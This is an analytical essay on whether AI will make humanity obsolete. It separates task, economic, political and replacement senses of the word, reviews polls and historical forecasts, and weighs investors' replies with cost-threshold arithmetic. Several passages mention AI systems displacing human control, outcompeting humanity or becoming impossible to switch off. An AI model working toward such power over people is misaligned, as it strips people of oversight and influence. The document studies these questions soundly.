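# The claim that AI will make humanity obsolete, and the reply that it is absurd or unimaginative

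## What it means to call humanity obsolete

People who say that artificial intelligence (AI) will make humanity obsolete mean that machines will do what people do so well and so cheaply that nobody will need people any more, first as workers and later perhaps as soldiers, officials or voters. Scientists, campaigners and heads of AI companies have made versions of this claim. Investors, chip makers and columnists have replied that it is absurd, that it shows a lack of imagination, or that it extends one trend in a straight line. The two sides often argue about different things, partly because "obsolete" has several meanings. Evidence that settles the question for one meaning may not settle it for the others.

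### Two public texts

The best-known wording of the claim comes from *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Two of the letter's four questions were whether to automate away all the jobs, "including the fulfilling ones", and whether to develop nonhuman minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The letter thus treated the loss of jobs and the obsolescence of humanity as separate worries, a distinction that much of the later argument has blurred.

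More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when Fortune reported on it that March, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The Future of Life Institute's count is now 31,810, though *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) gives a figure above 33,000. Both numbers are best treated as rough. The letter leaked before its launch, and the institute admitted that people had maliciously added false names (Future of Life Institute, 2023). It then tightened its checks and vouched for the names at the top of the list.

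The second text is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely. The phrase "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" appears in the paragraph of context above that demand, first in a list of concerns that ends with human extinction. Signing the Statement therefore commits a person to the prohibition but not to every concern on the list. For example, Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists the Nobel-winning economist Daron Acemoglu among the signatories, yet El Louadi and Ben Romdhane report that Acemoglu expects AI to have a fairly limited effect on the economy.

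A wide coalition signed the Statement, including Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Richard Branson. Fortune (2025) also lists Prince Harry and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, counted over 50,000 names soon after the launch, and the Future of Life Institute now lists 134,015. Critics such as the policy writer Dean Ball objected that the Statement contains no plan for enforcing a ban. Legislators have since begun to draft such plans. In September 2026, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence.

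The Statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, meaning AI that can do essentially any intellectual task a person can do. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane complain that writers use the two terms interchangeably. The institute's own definition of superintelligence also varies, since Hardin says in its press release that it would outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. The difference matters because people might still be better at the tasks covered by "essentially all" but not by "most". These definitions also cover only cognitive tasks, so a system could count as superintelligent and still be unable to do physical work such as fitting a boiler.

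Neither text argues that obsolescence will happen. The letter mentions it in a question, as something that "might" happen, and the Statement lists concerns that others have raised.

### Four senses of "obsolete"

*Task obsolescence*, the narrowest sense, occurs when a machine does a particular task well and cheaply enough that nobody needs a person for it. Observatories and armies used to employ people with the job title "computer" to do calculations by hand. Electronic machines replaced them, and they took up other work, in some cases programming the machines.

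*Economic obsolescence* means that people can no longer earn a living from any kind of work. No country has experienced this. In a hypothetical case, a translator loses her job to software, retrains as a bookkeeper and then as a nurse, and finds each time that a machine already does the work for less than she needs to live on.

*Political obsolescence* means that institutions no longer depend on people, so people lose the influence this dependence gave them. A government that gets its revenue from automated companies and its security from automated weapons has less reason to listen to citizens who pay little tax and do not serve in the army. Researchers call the slow form of this process gradual disempowerment. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, seems to have had something close to it in mind in 2026 when he wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", as Common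 Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

*Replacement*, the strongest sense, means that machines take humanity's place altogether. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti writes of swarms of autonomous systems "powerful enough to outcompete humanity", by which he means extinction rather than unemployment. He runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban, and his usage is typical of the campaign.

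People can easily slide from one sense of "obsolete" to another without noticing. Suppose a law firm buys a system that summarises leases faster and more cheaply than its junior lawyers do. A partner remarks that junior lawyers are obsolete. That is true of their work summarising leases but may not be true of the lawyers themselves, who also meet clients and appear in court. A colleague adds that machines will also learn whatever work the juniors retrain for. A third person concludes that ordinary people will soon have nothing left to bargain with. The three speakers have moved from the task sense to the economic sense and then to the political one, although their only evidence is about summarising leases.

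Published writing also shifts between meanings of obsolescence. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane ask in their title whether AI will render humanity obsolete, then write mostly about whether an indifferent superior intelligence might cause human extinction. In its summary of the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, the Future of Life Institute warns of a path on which companies "replace humans in ever more roles, concentrating power in unaccountable institutions". That sentence links lost jobs to lost influence without explaining how one leads to the other. "Replace" is also ambiguous, since it can describe an employer replacing a clerk or one species replacing another.

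Reassurances can also shift from one meaning of "obsolete" to another. A critic who shows that hiring held up after software took over a task has a good reply to anyone who inferred mass unemployment from that task, but hasn't yet addressed claims about armies or extinction.

### The argument in five premises

Put together from what its defenders say in different places, the case for obsolescence has five premises:

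1. Ability: machines will match every human ability.
2. New work: machines will also do whatever new work appears.
3. Cost: they will do all this more cheaply than people can.
4. Buyers: too few buyers will insist on having a person.
5. Loss: people whom nobody needs will lose income, influence or existence.

The ability premise requires more than AGI or even superintelligence, because plumbing, nursing and cooking involve physical work. Someone who expects AGI soon still has to add a forecast about robots. The premise about new work is needed because economies keep creating occupations, and a machine that could do every job that exists today might not be able to do the jobs that exist in ten years. Hinton's warning about jobs depends on this second premise.

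Suppose a person produces *q* units of work an hour and a machine produces the same unit at a cost of *c*. An employer who does not care which of them does the work will pay the person at most *c* × *q* an hour. If a clerk drafts ten letters an hour and a machine drafts one for $3, the clerk can earn at most $30 an hour. If the machine's cost falls to 50 cents, the limit is $5. Economic obsolescence begins when *c* × *q* falls below *s*, the hourly pay a person can live on, in every line of work open to people. This is a much stricter condition than machines being cheaper than workers at today's wages. In the $3 case, a clerk earning $35 an hour takes a pay cut and keeps working. Machines that make food and clothing cheaper would also lower *s*.

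How many livelihoods survive depends on how much buyers would spend on human work, and a few who insist on human priests, nannies or violinists would not be enough to save everyone's. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 81% of American adults said they would want both a human and an AI to read their medical scans, even if the AI alone had proved more accurate than a human. This offers only a hint of what people would spend, because respondents stated a preference over the telephone and were not quoted a price.

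The premise about loss combines three separate premises, about income, influence and existence. People who lose their wages can still have income from dividends, pensions or state payments. Whether they lose influence depends on what institutions need from them and what the law guarantees them regardless of that need. For people to stop existing, something else would have to happen, such as machines competing with them for land and energy or attacking them. The computer scientist David Duvenaud has written an essay on how obsolescence might lead from one of these losses to the next.

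The four senses draw on the premises very unequally:

| Sense | Ability | New work | Cost | Buyers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | For that task only | Not required | For that task only | For that task only | Not required |
| Economic | Almost everything people can sell | Required | Required, at less than a living wage | Required | Not required, unless the conclusion is poverty |
| Political | The roles on which institutions depend | In those roles | Helpful; a ruler may pay extra for obedience | Only the preferences of those in charge | Influence |
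| Replacement | Whatever machines need to keep themselves going | For their own upkeep | Only if markets squeeze people out | Only if markets squeeze people out | Existence |

Economic obsolescence is the most demanding of the four as far as markets go, because its first four premises must all be true. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance and treated them as independent would give the conclusion about a 41% chance. That person's estimate should be higher because the premises are not independent. One advance in AI could make machines more capable, cheaper and ready for new kinds of work at the same time. A critic still needs to refute only one of these premises to block the economic conclusion.

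A critic who shows that people will still have paid work may not have ruled out other kinds of obsolescence. Political obsolescence could come first, in a country that automates its army and tax offices while millions of people still cut hair and look after children. Machines that took humanity's place by force would not need to win customers. Similarly, persuading an audience that superintelligence could kill everyone does not show that wages will fall before it does.

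### Older versions of the claim

Samuel Butler, an English writer who was farming sheep in New Zealand, made an early version of the argument in 1863, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. In "Darwin among the Machines", a letter to a Christchurch newspaper, he treated machines as a form of life that was evolving faster than animals and concluded that people were creating their own successors. He urged his readers to destroy every machine. He thought people would otherwise live on among machines much as horses and dogs live among people, well fed but no longer in charge. His argument does not involve prices or wages, and the future he described is closer to political obsolescence than to extinction.

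In *Cybernetics* (1948), the mathematician Norbert Wiener predicted that automatic machines would devalue routine judgement as steam engines had devalued muscle, until people of average ability or less had nothing to sell that anyone would pay for. Two years later, in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he compared the automatic machine to slave labour and argued that anyone who competes with slaves has to accept the terms on which slaves work. This is an early version of the cost premise. Wiener did not extend his claim to workers of above-average ability, and he thought society could respond by valuing people for something other than what they sell.

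Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought the discussion back to power in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay for *Wired* in 2000. Much of it concerns technologies that copy themselves and run out of control. But Joy also reprinted a passage he had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which describes people gradually becoming dependent on machines without anyone seizing power. They accept the machines' decisions because the results are better, until affairs are so complex that switching the machines off would be suicide. Joy had been troubled to learn that Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", wrote the passage, and that he still found some merit in it.

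In 2014, the educational video maker CGP Grey brought the economic claim to a mass audience with "Humans Need Not Apply", a short film on YouTube. Grey disputed the belief that displaced workers will always find something new to do. He compared workers to horses, as the economist Wassily Leontief had done a generation earlier, and argued that a machine only has to do a job better than the person who holds it, not perfectly, to take that job.

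In *Homo Deus* (2016), Harari linked the economic claim to the political one. He predicted a "useless class" of unemployable people. He suggested that modern states had given the masses schools, clinics and votes partly because they needed workers and soldiers, and that they might stop doing so once machines could fill both roles. He later signed both Future of Life Institute texts.

### How many people share the fear

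Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, of the University of Cambridge, reviewed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction about intelligent machines and identified four hopes, each with a matching fear. They paired the hope of a life free from work, which they called ease, with the fear of obsolescence. The other fears are inhumanity (people losing their identity in the pursuit of longer life), alienation (people preferring machines to each other) and uprising.

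*Scary Robots*, a 2019 paper by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, reports an online survey of 1,078 people, weighted to match the British population, on how far the public shares these ideas. Respondents who had heard of AI judged eight short statements. Obsolescence was the best known, at 55%. It worried 51%, level with alienation and ahead of uprising at 45%, and 35% thought it likely to come true. Cave and colleagues concede that the statement was badly worded. Respondents read that AI might make people over-reliant on machines and "replace the need for humans in jobs, relationships and socialising". The researchers had meant to ask about jobs, and the results don't show how many of the 51% were thinking about friendship.

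American pollsters have since asked more specific questions. In a March 2026 telephone poll, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked 800 employed adults, "How concerned are you that artificial intelligence may make your job obsolete". Thirty per cent were very or somewhat concerned, up from 21% in April 2025, and 48% were not concerned at all. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports a similar result from Gallup, with 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year before.

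People are more pessimistic about other people's jobs than about their own. In the same Quinnipiac survey, 70% of all adults expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier. When the Pew Research Center (2026) asked about the next 20 years, 71% expected fewer jobs and 5% expected more. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports a poll in which 53% feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. These answers are consistent with people's confidence about their own jobs, because the number of jobs can fall while most people who have one keep it, though perhaps most people do overrate their own safety. None of these questions covers economic obsolescence, since a person can expect fewer jobs in 2046 without thinking that there will be none worth having.

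Some polls address the broader claim, with mixed success. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports on an Elon University survey that gave respondents two opposing statements. Sixty-four per cent agreed that AI, "by replacing human beings in most tasks", would "undermine our sense of purpose and meaning in life"; 36% preferred the view that it would free people to find greater purpose. Both statements assume that AI will take over many tasks, so the poll measures how people feel about that prospect, not whether they expect it. It is also unclear who was surveyed, since the report describes the sample in one place as US adults and in another as adults who use AI language models.

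The Future of Life Institute released a poll alongside its Statement. Hardin reports that 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark summarized this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That is a stronger claim than saying 95% did not support the status quo, and the 95% presumably include people with no opinion.

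A poll that ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos published in October 2026 comes closer than any other to separating the senses of "obsolete". *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, from The Pulse of NH, reports that 65% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, 62% saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. The question about decisions concerns dependence on a tool, which is only part of political obsolescence. No pollster seems to have asked whether governments and companies will continue to need the public.

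## The reply that the fear is a failure of imagination

Most Americans expect AI to leave fewer jobs. Some investors and executives think people expect this because they can see which jobs a machine threatens, while hardly anyone can picture the jobs that will appear afterwards. This argument responds to the claim that AI will make people economically obsolete, and those who make it rarely discuss armies, governments or extinction.

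### Wants, knowledge and ideas

David George (2026), a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gives the fullest version of this reply in *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy*. He agrees that the price of thinking is collapsing, that AI will eliminate some tasks and shrink some occupations, and that the transition may hurt, but he denies that this adds up to permanent unemployment across the economy. He says people who predict that commit the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken assumption that an economy holds a fixed amount of work for people and machines to share. He argues that when a powerful input gets cheap, people find new uses for it, as they did with fossil fuels. The fear makes sense, he says, only if "human wants and ideas suddenly freeze" just as intelligence gets cheap, which he calls absurd. In 2000, he writes, it was easy to imagine travel agents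 losing their jobs but much harder to imagine an industry that helps mid-sized companies move their computing to the cloud. The firm added the subtitle "No evidence, no imagination, no understanding of humans" when it sent the essay out in its newsletter.

John Tamny, who edits the opinion site RealClearMarkets, had made the argument more exuberantly in August 2023. In a column about the Future of Life Institute's open letter, he answered "One can only hope!" to its question about nonhuman minds that might obsolete and replace us. He thinks Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, tacitly assumes that humans have reached the frontier of knowledge, when they have barely begun to learn. Tamny sees progress in people being able to forget what they once needed to know. Farming was the most valuable knowledge two centuries ago, he says, but most brilliant people today would not last much more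 than a week on a farm. He calls the tractor and fertilizer the biggest job killers in history and says we should rejoice if AI eliminates even more jobs.

Tamny quotes the letter's question about minds but answers its separate question about jobs. A few lines after his "resounding yes", he writes that machines do not replace us so much as free us for other things. He has therefore said yes to something much milder than what the letter asks about.

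Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told CNN in July 2025 that productivity gains turn into job losses "if the world runs out of ideas" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Jensen Huang says AI isn’t likely to cause mass layoffs*). He said productivity and employment have risen together over the past 300, 100 and 60 years because people had plenty of ideas and could carry out more of them as they became more productive.

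Read strictly, Huang's remark covers only what happens if ideas run out. It doesn't imply that jobs are safe while ideas last, just as "the car will stop if the petrol runs out" doesn't imply that a car with petrol will keep going. Huang needs that stronger claim, and he bases it on the historical record. He also expects AI to help people come up with new ideas. That would make a shortage of ideas less likely, but it would also make new ideas less likely to require people, since a machine that can suggest a new product might also design and sell it.

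### Employers without imagination

In March 2026 Huang accused a different group, executives who cut jobs, of lacking imagination. At Nvidia's annual conference, the television host Jim Cramer asked him why technology companies kept cutting staff and crediting AI for it. "Because you're out of imagination," Huang replied, according to Moneywise's *Jensen Huang calls out CEOs laying off workers*. Companies with imagination, he said, "will do more with more". If he is right about these executives, their employees have good reason to fear for their jobs.

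The two remarks are less comforting together than either is alone, because job losses follow when ideas run out, and the leaders of some very large employers have run out of them. Whether AI creates or destroys jobs at a company then depends, at least in the short run, on what its managers decide to do with it. George may be right that human wants never stop growing, but we can't predict from that what those managers will decide.

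Meta's case also fits Huang's diagnosis badly. Shibu (2026), in *CEOs Are Blaming AI for Layoffs*, reports that Meta cut 8,000 jobs in May, partly to help pay for a planned $145 billion of spending on AI this year. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said the company was building towards a future in which AI agents "primarily do the work". The people behind this plan are ambitious, and their plan is consistent with Huang's slogan, since they intend to do more with more chips and fewer people.

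That same month, Huang told the broadcaster Channel NewsAsia that executives who linked job losses to AI were being lazy, since AI had "just arrived" and could hardly have cost anyone a job yet. In March, however, he had accepted that companies were cutting jobs because of AI and had blamed the people in charge. He may have been talking about different companies in May.

### From unforeseen jobs to human jobs

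George, Tamny and Huang share an argument that none of them sets out in full. It runs roughly like this:

1. People in the past could not foresee most of the jobs that later generations would do.
2. We are no better at this than they were.
3. So we would fail to picture the jobs of 2050 whether or not any were coming.
4. So our failure to picture them is no evidence that they will not come.

This is a good argument, as a little arithmetic shows. Suppose that when new kinds of work are coming, people fail to foresee them 95% of the time. When no new work is coming, they fail every time, because there is nothing to foresee. Someone who starts out thinking the two outcomes equally likely, and then can't picture a single new job, should raise her estimate that there will be none only from 50% to about 51%.

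Being unable to think of a new job doesn't show that there will be none, though plenty of people reason as if it did. But it is no reason to expect new jobs either. Optimists have to base that expectation on the historical record, which comes from a period when no machine could do most of the new work.

The argument also doesn't show that people will do the new jobs. Someone can expect many new occupations to appear and still believe that machines will do them.

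George overlooks this possibility when he states his opponents' view. He first has them say that if AI can do our thinking for us, humanity's "moat", its protection against competition, disappears. He then paraphrases this as the belief that we have already done all the thinking we will ever need. This changes the claim from one about who does the thinking to one about how much thinking remains to be done, and George refutes only the latter. He repeats the mistake in a footnote, where he admits that demand for some goods has a limit, since few households want a third car, and concludes that pessimists must think demand for cognition has reached its limit too. But a pessimist can suppose that demand for thinking is endless and that machines will meet it.

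George gives good reasons to expect total cognitive output to grow, but the pessimist is worried about the human share. Suppose that people produce all of today's output, 100 units, and that the total then rises to 1,000, the tenfold increase George mentions. If people produce a tenth of the new total, they produce as much as before, but if they produce a twentieth, human output has halved despite the growth in the total.

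George does address the share. He expects automation to take over the repetitive parts of a job and move people up to harder work, and he notes that companies are hiring software engineers again. This may well be right for now, but it is a claim about what AI can't do, and it needs its own evidence because the growth of human wants has no bearing on it. One of the new frontiers he names is robotics, where part of the new work is building machines to do physical jobs.

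Tamny's version has the same gap. There may always be more to learn, but machines may be the ones to learn it. People freed from farm work by mechanisation could move into offices and hospitals partly because tractors couldn't do the jobs there.

An anonymous reader made a similar objection in a comment on George's newsletter. The reader wrote that past growth kept people at the centre because they were uniquely able to use tools and accumulate knowledge, and that machines might soon take over most of both. The economist Anton Korinek says something similar in Lichtenberg (2026), *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*. He argues that if developers succeed in building AGI, the result will not be another Industrial Revolution that eventually rewards workers, because labour itself will become "optional for the economy". His conclusion depends on AGI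 being built. George could reply that AGI is a long way off, or that it will never do the higher work he has in mind. Either reply would answer Korinek directly, but it would be a claim about machines, and George has chosen to argue about wants.

### When a failure to imagine counts as evidence

The philosopher Daniel Dennett warned his colleagues in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) against mistaking a failure of imagination for an insight into necessity. He was writing about consciousness, where people often move from "I can't conceive how a machine could have experiences" to "no machine could have them". The first statement is about the speaker, so it supports the second only if she has some reason to think she would have managed to imagine such a machine if one were possible.

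Sometimes there is such a reason. If an experienced mechanic can think of only one fault that would make an engine sound the way it does, that is some evidence that no other fault is the cause, because she has heard hundreds of engines and usually thinks of the right fault. Nobody has a comparable record at predicting occupations, which is why the woman in the example above learned so little from failing to think of any.

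Dennett's warning applies to George as well. George writes that the story of a job apocalypse "only works" if wants freeze, which is a claim of necessity. A single counterexample would refute it, and there is an obvious one, in which wants keep growing and machines meet them. George may have good reasons to think this unlikely, but he hasn't shown that it is absurd.

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke distinguished failures of imagination from failures of nerve. In a failure of nerve, a forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot see that they point to an inescapable conclusion. His best example is the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued at the start of the twentieth century that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could carry a person on a long flight. Newcomb allowed that a wholly new discovery, such as a way to neutralise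 gravity, might change this, so Clarke did not accuse him of lacking imagination. Newcomb's mistake was failing to see that the means of flight already existed.

A failure of imagination, in Clarke's sense, happens when a forecaster handles the known facts correctly but the vital ones are still undiscovered, and he refuses to admit that they might exist. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that astronomers could never know the chemical composition of the stars. Within decades they could work it out from starlight with the spectroscope. Clarke faults Comte for saying "never", but not for failing to imagine the instrument, since no one could have imagined it.

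On this definition, George's charge is fair against anyone who says that no new kinds of work will ever appear, but not against a pessimist who says that new work will probably appear and that machines will probably do it.

The other label, "failure of nerve", might fit George. He agrees that machine thinking is getting better and cheaper, but assumes that some higher work will stay with people. If the facts he accepts lead to machines doing that work too, then he has stopped short of the conclusion, as Newcomb did. If AI stops improving before then, he has judged correctly. We can't know whether the label fits until we know which of these will happen, so it can't help us predict the outcome.

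Clarke's own predictions are a problem for anyone who thinks a good imagination removes the fear of obsolescence. In a 1970 article for a Caltech magazine, he described a chief engineer at the British Post Office who saw no need for the telephone because Britain had plenty of messenger boys. Clarke called this a failure of imagination, since the engineer could see the telephone only as a substitute for the boys. George makes nearly the same complaint about people who fear AI. Yet in the same article Clarke predicted "full unemployment", with no function for people who had only clerical or executive skills, and he expected education and entertainment to become the largest industries. In a chapter of *Profiles of the Future* called "The Obsolescence of Man", he says there is every reason to expect machines to become much more intelligent than their builders.

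Clarke was also often wrong. In the 1970 article, he predicted that ultra-intelligent machines would probably arrive by 2001, that cities would disappear, and that an improved chimpanzee would ease the shortage of servants. He claimed that too much imagination is much rarer than too little, but he drew his cases from scientists who had wrongly said that something was impossible. He could have collected wrong predictions that something was coming at least as easily, including some of his own.

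### The charge turned round

People who fear AI have also accused those who dismiss it of lacking imagination. In August 2019, Elon Musk debated Jack Ma, then chairman of the Chinese e-commerce group Alibaba, at a conference in Shanghai. Musk said that AI researchers' biggest mistake was to assume that they themselves were intelligent. "A lot of them cannot imagine something smarter than themselves," he added, as GeekWire reported.

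Ma then said, "Human beings can never create another thing that is smarter than human beings," according to the edited exchanges in Caixin's *When Elon Met Jack* (2019). He argued that computers could be clever, which comes from knowledge, but only people could be smart, which comes from experience. He didn't explain why a machine can't learn from experience, and Go programs had already taught themselves by playing millions of games. He also said he had never seen a computer invent a human being. Concluding from this that it can never happen is the mistake Dennett described.

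Ma was optimistic about jobs, saying both that "we're going to have a lot of jobs" and that "we don't need a lot of jobs", according to People Matters' *The Future of Jobs and AI*. He thought that in 20 or 30 years people could get by working four hours a day, three days a week. That is three hours less than the 15-hour week that the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted almost a century ago. George uses Keynes's prediction as his standard example of how wrong such forecasts are. Ma and George both say that AI is nothing to fear, but they disagree about whether people will go on working much.

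Musk's answer on jobs bears on the argument from unforeseen work. He said that AI would make jobs "kind of pointless" and that the last one left would probably be writing AI, until AI wrote its own software (ITPro, *Ma and Musk trade clashing view in AI threat*). Optimists like to cite occupations such as programming, which almost nobody in 1940 could have foreseen, but Musk imagined a machine doing that job too. So far the job has survived. George reports that listings for software developers have been rising since the start of 2025, though he admits that it is too soon to credit AI.

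The reverse charge is a fair reply to Ma, who said "never". It is weaker against a critic who can imagine such a machine but doubts that anyone will build it soon or that it will be cheap, because being able to imagine a machine doesn't make it likely. In the same debate, Musk said that games would progress from Pong, the early video game, to being indistinguishable from reality "if you assume any rate of improvement at all". But games could keep improving and never reach that point, if each improvement is smaller than the last.

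Ma also remarked that 99.99% of all predictions about the future had been wrong. Musk joked, "Including that one?" Anyone who distrusts forecasts that much must also give up the comforting ones, including Ma's own forecast that there will be plenty of jobs.

### Who profits from each view

Each side suspects the other of a commercial motive. Lichtenberg points out that a16z has invested billions of dollars in AI companies, and that a public that thinks AI destroys jobs may demand regulation and slow its adoption. Huang's company sells the chips AI runs on, so it would also profit if businesses followed his advice to "do more with more."

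People who warn about AI face the same suspicion. In May 2023, more than 350 researchers and executives, including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Popular Science that the statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" and thought it distracted regulators from present harms such as exploited labour and stolen data. The writer Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to a man in a fight who shouts "hold me back!", as the magazine's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* reports. A product that could end the world must be very powerful, which may make customers want it more. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, replied that many people in the field held these fears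 privately. If so, the fears are probably sincere, though they could still be mistaken.

Tamny also suggests, as speculation, that Tegmark and the others want the world to need them as its rescuers, or that they know more commercial minds will soon eclipse them and are trying to delay it. He gives no evidence for either motive.

These suspicions do little to settle the dispute, partly because the same financial interest can lead a company to say opposite things. An AI company may gain by telling investors that its software can do the work of a department, and also by telling voters that nobody will lose a job. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. In May 2026, while announcing tools for Wall Street, he mentioned Jevons's argument that people use more of a thing as it gets cheaper.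 He had a financial interest in AI on both occasions, so we can't use that interest to decide which remark to believe.

A speaker's motive matters most when listeners have only the speaker's word. If a laboratory's chief executive describes a system that nobody outside has tested, or Huang describes what his customers are planning, it is reasonable to believe them a little less because of what they stand to gain. Motive matters less for George's central argument, because anyone can check whether its conclusion follows from its premises. More work does not necessarily mean more human work, and that gap in the argument would be just as wide if George had no investments. His motive matters more for his choice of evidence. Lichtenberg notes that the papers George cites are real, but an investor in AI still has a reason to pick the reassuring ones, and a careful reader will look for the others.

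Lichtenberg also complains that a16z says little about what happens if it is wrong. Governments that trusted the optimists might then have millions of people out of work and no safety net or retraining programmes able to cope with that many. Wrongly trusting the pessimists would also do harm, such as delaying useful tools. A government deciding whether to prepare for mass unemployment may reasonably want more certainty than an investor needs before buying shares, though none of this makes either forecast more likely to be true.

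## The charge of linear thinking

Investors and columnists also accuse people who fear obsolescence of extending one trend in a straight line. Some of those people make the same accusation in return, and both sides can be right because they are talking about different trends.

### Which line is too straight

George complains that people who fear AI "freeze-frame the collapsing cost of cognition, and call it the whole movie". They see software take over one task, then ten, and assume this will continue until no tasks remain. In his view, they treat the technology as the only thing that changes and leave out the new demand and new jobs that follow when a task gets cheaper.

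Ray Kurzweil made the opposite complaint in his 2001 essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns". He argued that most people take an "intuitive linear" view of technology, expecting the next few years to bring as much progress as the past few. He thought technology grows exponentially, by a constant percentage rather than a constant amount, so that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2001. *Thinking linearly in an exponential world*, an essay on Substack, illustrates the idea with an old riddle about a lily pad that doubles in size every day and covers a pond on day 30. Many people guess that it covers half the pond on day 15, but it covers only 3% on day 25 and reaches half on day 29.

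Kurzweil's complaint is about how fast machines improve, while George's is about how the economy responds. A forecaster can make both mistakes at once, by expecting only slightly better chatbots and then subtracting the jobs they can do from today's total. George doesn't make the mistake Kurzweil describes, since he agrees that the price of thinking is collapsing, but he also extrapolates. His main reason for expecting the labour market to adjust is that it always has, and he concludes that it "will almost certainly happen again". That's a reasonable forecast if whatever caused past adjustments is still at work. Every forecast extends some past pattern, so "linear thinking" is a good objection only when the critic can explain why that pattern will change.

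Other sceptics accept that AI has been improving exponentially but expect the curve to flatten. The lily pad example fits their case as well as Kurzweil's, because the pads can't keep doubling after they cover the pond on day 30. AI developers need chips, electricity and money, and they can't keep doubling their use of all of these for ever. Kurzweil replied that each technology does flatten, but a new one then takes over, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. This has happened repeatedly in computing, but that doesn't guarantee it will happen again, and nobody can tell from the steep part of a curve whether a successor will be ready when it levels off.

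### A threshold in numbers

Suppose a machine can do a certain job but costs 16 times as much as a person for the same work, and its cost halves every five years. It costs 8 times as much after five years, 4 times as much after ten, twice as much after fifteen, and the same after twenty. During those twenty years, no employer who cares only about cost buys one, and a statistician counting jobs sees no effect. By year 25 the machine costs half as much as a person and the job is disappearing, although the machine's cost has fallen at the same rate throughout.

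This cliff doesn't depend on exponential growth. If the machine's cost fell linearly, by three-quarters of a person's cost each year, it would still drop from 16 times a person's cost to the same as a person's in twenty years, and the job would start to disappear on the same date. The displacement is sudden because employers choose whichever option is cheaper, so a small change in cost near the point of equality reverses their choice. Someone with a linear view of technology can therefore predict sudden displacement.

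Flattening protects a job only if the machine's cost levels off above a person's. Suppose the machine starts at 16 times a person's cost, its cost can't fall below some floor, and the excess over that floor halves every five years. With a floor of 1.5 times a person's cost, the machine never becomes cheaper and the job is safe. With a floor of half a person's cost, the machine becomes cheaper after about 25 years, compared with 20 if there is no floor. After ten years, the machine costs 5.1 times as much as a person with the higher floor, 4.4 times with the lower floor, and 4 times with no floor. Real data are much noisier, so an observer would struggle to tell these cases apart. A critic who says that exponentials flatten is probably right, but still has to argue that this one will flatten before it reaches the cost of a person.

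Real economies contain many tasks, and the gap between a machine's cost and a person's differs from task to task. If a machine's cost starts at *R* times a person's and halves every five years, it matches the person's after 5 × log₂ *R* years, so each doubling of *R* gives the worker five more years. Take six equally large tasks for which *R* is 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. Machines match people's costs on one of them every five years for thirty years, so people lose their work in waves, with some time in between to find something else. If *R* instead lies between 12 and 20 for all six, machines match people's costs on every task between about year 18 and year 22. Machines improve at the same rate in both cases. How abruptly people lose work depends on how widely *R* varies across tasks, which a chart of machine progress doesn't show.

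Workers can also delay the date by accepting lower pay. In this example, halving their pay delays it by five years. But they can halve it only a few times before it reaches *s*, the least a person can live on.

### What happened to the horse

Horses are the favourite historical example of such a threshold. USDA's *Horses and Mules*, a table from the US Department of Agriculture, gives census counts of the animals on American farms:

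| Year | Horses and mules (millions) | Change since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 4.3 | |
| 1850 | 4.9 | +13% |
| 1860 | 7.4 | +51% |
| 1870 | 8.3 | +12% |
| 1880 | 12.2 | +47% |
| 1890 | 17.5 | +44% |
| 1900 | 21.5 | +23% |
| 1910 | 24.0 | +12% |
| 1920 | 25.2 | +5% |
| 1930 | 18.9 | −25% |
| 1940 | 13.9 | −26% |
| 1950 | 7.6 | −45% |
| 1959 | 2.9 | −61% |

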